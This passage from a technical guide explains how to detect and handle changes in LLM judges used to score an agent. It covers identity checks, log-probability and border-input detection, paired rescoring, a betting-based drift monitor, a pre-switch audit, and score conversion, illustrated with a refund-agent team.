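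Human standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of AI models that had not changed. For 17 of 18 models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly, by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month across all 18. Subtracting the trend in pairs that didn't involve the model reduced the average to 0.19 points. When the refund team adds new anchors, it should have the same people relabel some old ones without seeing the earlier labels. If they now fail work that people used to pass, the standard has changed and the old labels need revision.

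### Quick identity checks

An identity check tests only whether the provider is still serving the same judge, so it needs few items and no human labels. At three points in the study, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature 0, and planned to stop if the pattern of scores shifted. The check detected the loss of access to Claude Sonnet 4, but this was easy because every request failed. Sonnet 4 had completed only one check, less than three minutes before its last Portuguese score, so no check covered the start of its run. A team should run the check before and after each batch.

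Checking 12 transcripts gives only a rough warning that the judge has changed. If a new judge reverses 15% of verdicts, the chance of at least one reversal among 12 random transcripts is 86%. But if an unchanged judge reverses 5% of its verdicts on a rerun, the chance is still 46%. A reversal therefore justifies a larger check but doesn't prove that the model is new.

More sensitive checks use the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages several requests and tests whether the averages have changed. It could detect a single step of further training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's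 prices. The researchers followed 189 hosted models for more than four months. At one provider, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 models. However, only 23% of the models available to them through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

A second method needs only the text the model returns. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a temperature near 0, a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so a prompt that used to produce both tokens starts to produce only one. They found these prompts by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that gave different answers. For most hosted models, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method relies on a very low temperature, so it doesn't suit judges that no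 longer accept that setting.

Both methods can detect changes too small to alter any verdict, but they would miss an edit to the judge's prompt or parser because they don't use either. Running a few real grading requests tests the prompt and parser.

| Check | Items | Human labels | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | About 12 transcripts or a few short prompts | None | Whether something in the served judge may have changed |
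| Paired rescoring | 20 to 100 transcripts | None, only the old scores | Whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient, and by how much |
| Full calibration set | About 200 transcripts | All | How often the judge is wrong in each direction |

### Rescoring the same work

Paired rescoring compares a judge's new scores with its old scores for the same items. Differences in quality between the items cancel out, so a small set can reveal a shift. Sunkavalli tested this with the five version changes in the essay study, using the average of three calls for each score. With 20 essays, the test detected four of the five changes at least 86% of the time each, and it raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a shift of 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. Tracking agreement with human scores was less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected the largest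 shift, of 133 points, only 77% of the time, and it couldn't show whether scores had gone up or down.

The number of items for a power of 80% is roughly

n = (2.8 × s / d)²

where d is the smallest shift the team wants to detect, s is the standard deviation of the individual differences, and 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 used earlier for sample sizes. Suppose the refund team's new judge fails 13% of transcripts that the old one passed and passes 2% that the old one failed. The shift is 11 points and s is about 0.37, so the team needs about 90 transcripts.

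That calculation is for a single test, and repeating the test raises the chance of a false alarm here too. At the 5% level, 30 independent nightly tests have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### A monitor that separates the judge from the agent

*Who Drifted* proposes a monitor that a team can check after every score without raising the false alarm rate. It also helps to show whether the agent or the judge has changed. It works as follows:

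1. A cheap judge scores every item, and a stronger judge scores a random 30% to correct it. A running bet on these main scores gains money when they fall below their usual level.
2. After every fifth item, the stronger judge also rescores one anchor, drawn at random from 200. A second bet gains money when the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels moves away from its starting value.
3. Each bet raises an alarm when it reaches a set multiple of its original stake.
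4. If only the main alarm has gone off, the monitor waits for another 300 items. If the anchor alarm went off earlier or does so during the wait, the verdict is that the judge changed. Otherwise, the verdict is that the agent changed.

The refund team could apply the second bet to its 100 good and 100 bad anchors. The old judge passes 95 of the good anchors and 25 of the bad ones. One possible bet that the judge has become stricter starts with $1. For each anchor, the program multiplies the balance by 1.05 if the judge agrees with the label, by 1.55 if it fails good work, and by 0.55 if it passes bad work. With the old judge, these outcomes occur 85%, 2.5% and 12.5% of the time, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 and the bet is fair. The new judge passes 90 good anchors and 5 bad ones, which raises the average multiplier to about 1.06. A typical run then reaches $20 after about 60 anchors.

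An alarm at $20 limits false alarms to 5% because a fair bet can't make money on average, whatever rule the team uses for stopping. Suppose the judge hasn't changed and the team stops as soon as it has $20. If a share p of such runs reached $20, those runs alone would contribute at least 20 × p dollars to the average. The other runs can't end below zero, because the team never bets more than it has. The average can't exceed the original $1, so p can't exceed 1/20. This is called Ville's inequality, and it holds however often the team looks.

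Making several bets at once requires a higher limit for each. A team that bets on both a stricter and a more lenient judge has two chances of a false alarm, so it must wait until one of the bets reaches $40 to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. In the experiments, the monitor made ten bets on the anchors (two directions for each of five criteria) and allowed a 10% total chance of a false alarm, so the limit for each bet was 100 times the stake.

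The experiments simulated streams of 1,200 scored chatbot answers, with a change after the first 300. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and the monitor raised a judge alarm in all 60 runs. The comparison with other detectors lists 97%, apparently because two alarms came before the change. Detection typically took about 500 items. With 50 anchors, rescored after every twentieth item, the monitor caught the change in only 4 of 60 runs.

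The new model was more lenient, so it couldn't have set off the main alarm, which responds only to falling scores. A stricter prompt was therefore a harder test. The monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, half of which also included a real decline in the agent. When it waited for 50 items instead of 300, it was correct in 91 runs. The refund team runs 240 trials a night, so waiting for 300 items would delay the verdict by one or two nights. The team could avoid the wait by rescoring the whole anchor set as soon as the main alarm goes off.

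The comparison method was a rolling z-test, which repeats an ordinary significance test on recent scores after every anchor. It raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. On a second dataset, of text summaries, the z-test's false-alarm rate was 67%. On that dataset, the monitor correctly attributed the change in all 120 runs with the stricter prompt, but detected the new model in only 50 of 60.

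These results are good, but all 60 runs sampled the same version change and the same 1,500 or so items, so they measure how reliably the monitor detects that change and not how many other upgrades it would catch. The monitor also missed 17 of 60 real declines in the agent when the judge hadn't changed. When both change, it reports only the judge's change, so the team still has to check the agent with a judge it trusts.

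### An audit before the switch

The checks described so far detect that a judge has changed. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to decide what to do about it, ideally before the new judge scores anything important. Both versions of the judge score the anchors several times, and the team answers three questions in order.

| Question | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped separating good work from bad? | More than half of its scores are identical, or sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Withhold the new judge |
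| Has the order of the work changed? | The two versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version do | Rescore the work, or keep the old judge |
| Has only the scale moved? | More than 10% of accept or reject decisions differ | Recalibrate, by converting old scores to the new scale |

The researchers chose the thresholds by convention and wrote them down as a rule only after they had data from the three open-weight pairs, so the rule's success on those pairs is weak evidence that it works. They also reset the 10% threshold using two pairs at a time and applied it to the third. The rule led to a suitable response each time, which shows that the exact threshold matters little for these pairs.

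The better test used two pairs of hosted models that were not used to set the thresholds. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 changed 12.5% of decisions on the anchors, and moving from DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro changed 16.7%. Both new judges still separated sound from flawed work, so the recommendation under the rule was to recalibrate. The researchers then had the GPT judges score 220 more proposals. Scores shifted by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.45 on the anchors, and 33% of decisions differed. Converting the old scores reduced the share that differed to 19%. The researchers didn't repeat this larger check for DeepSeek.

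However, this test applied only the first and third thresholds. Under the second, the GPT pair would have needed rescoring, because the two versions' rankings on the anchors correlated at 0.85, while repeated runs of the same version correlated at 0.89 and 0.92. The three open-weight pairs miss the second threshold in the same way, so a team that follows the questions strictly may have to rescore after nearly every upgrade. The advice to withhold a judge has not been tested on any new pair.

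About 24 well-mixed anchors were usually enough to recognise a working judge. A result close to a threshold needs more anchors. The GPT pair's 12.5% was close enough that smaller samples of its anchors gave the same answer only about 70% of the time.

The first threshold also needs adapting for a judge that answers only true or false, because one of the two verdicts will always make up at least half the total. The refund team can use Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) instead. It is 0.70 for the old judge and 0.85 for the new one, so the team has no reason to withhold the new judge.

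### Moving the refund agent to a new judge

The team should start moving to a new judge as soon as the provider announces a retirement date for the old one, while both are available. It draws 1,000 recent transcripts at random and has both judges score them and the anchors, using the same prompt, settings and parser. Each judge scores 200 of the transcripts twice. If each judge reverses about 4% of its own verdicts but the two judges disagree on 15%, they differ by much more than random variation would explain.

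Next, people read the 150 transcripts on which the judges disagreed, without seeing which judge gave which verdict. The table shows what they would find. It also includes the correct labels for the other 850 transcripts, though the team wouldn't normally have those labels.

| Old verdict and new verdict | Transcripts | Actually good | Actually bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | 540 | 525 | 15 |
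| Pass, fail | 130 | 45 | 85 |
| Fail, pass | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Fail, fail | 310 | 15 | 295 |

The new judge is right on 100 of the 150 reversals and wrong on the other 50. Both judges give the same verdict on the remaining 850 transcripts, so reading the reversals is enough to show that the new judge is more accurate by 50 verdicts in 1,000, or 5 percentage points. Reading only the reversals doesn't reveal the 30 mistakes that both judges make, but the anchors can show how common such mistakes are.

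The reversals also show which kinds of conversation the new judge grades differently. Suppose many of the 45 good conversations it wrongly failed are correct refusals that don't quote the policy. The team could tell the judge that a paraphrase is enough. That would create a new judge configuration, so the team would have to test it on transcripts that weren't used to make the edit.

The team then needs to adjust its thresholds. Suppose it blocks any release with a pass rate below 65%. With the old judge, that score corresponds to a true success rate of 57%. An agent with that true rate would score about 54% with the new judge, so the equivalent threshold is about 54%. Keeping the threshold at 65% would require a true rate of 71%, which is stricter than the team intended. With 100 anchors of each kind, the 54% estimate could be off by about 7 points, so the team should check it by using the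 new judge to rescore stored transcripts from a release it accepted and one it rejected.

Finally, the team marks the change of judge in its records. The chart of weekly scores has a separate line for each judge. The lines overlap for the period when both judges were running, but they are not joined. The entry for the change lists both configurations, the error rates, the number of reversals, the old and new thresholds and the reason for the switch. It should also link to the 1,000 transcripts and both sets of verdicts so someone can repeat the comparison later.

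If the provider retires the old judge without warning, the team can still compare the new judge's verdicts with the old ones in its records. But it won't know how much the old judge's verdicts varied at random unless it measured that earlier.

### When converting old scores is enough

The surest way to compare an earlier agent with the current one is to have the new judge score the earlier agent's stored transcripts. Suppose a version from the spring scored 60% with the old judge, and the current version scores 56% with the new one. If the new judge gives the spring transcripts 47.5%, the agent has improved by 8.5 points, and the apparent 4-point decline came from the change of judge.

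If the team has deleted those transcripts, perhaps to protect customers' privacy, it can convert the pass rate instead. From the two judges' error rates,

new pass rate = 1.21 × old pass rate − 0.25

which also turns 60% into about 47.5%. This works for an average as long as each judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions of the agent. It can't convert a single verdict. Of the 670 conversations that the old judge passed, 540 pass again and 130 fail, and the old verdict alone doesn't show which are which.

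Essay scores have the same limitation. When Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to adjust each judge, the false decline of 133 points between two Sonnet versions shrank to 0.1 points on average, though a single adjustment would typically be off by about 7 points. Errors on individual essays fell much less. Across the judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 160 after a simple shift, and to 154 when the adjustment also rescaled the scores. After adjustment, one severe judge still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark, down from 57%.

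More flexible conversions don't always help. Percentile matching, for example, converts a score at the judge's 80th percentile to the score at the human 80th percentile. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 ways of adjusting judge scores to human ones, and a version of percentile matching ranked first overall. In Sunkavalli's test, percentile matching did worse than a simple shift, with a typical error of 178 points. This may be because the first study used five-point scales, while Sunkavalli had only 100 essays to match a scale with many more levels. Subasic and colleagues also rewarded methods for reproducing the overall spread of human scores, which is a different goal from getting each score right.

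None of these adjustments made the judges better at ranking. In Subasic and colleagues' comparison, the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 both before and after. A conversion that always maps higher scores to higher scores can't change how replies are ranked. It can fix a threshold when only the scale has moved, but not an incorrect list of the ten best replies.

Zhang and Yang model a judge as adding up weighted criteria. They prove that a conversion from old scores to new ones that keeps the order can be exact only if the new weights are all the same positive multiple of the old ones. If the weights change in any other way, as in the earlier example where the new judge swapped the weights of accuracy and warmth, a varied enough set of replies will include some that change places, and no such conversion can reproduce the new scores.

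A conversion can widen the gap between versions, as happened with their Gemma judges. The old version had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, so they gave almost no information about how to convert scores outside that range. Converting with a line fitted to 24 anchors made the average gap between the versions' scores on other proposals about 13 times as large. Even with 40 anchors, every conversion the researchers tried predicted the new scores less accurately than the unconverted old scores did.

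The refund team can test a conversion in the same way before relying on it, by fitting it on half of the transcripts that both judges have scored and checking it on the other half. If the conversion fails this check and the older transcripts no longer exist, the team should end the old series at the break.
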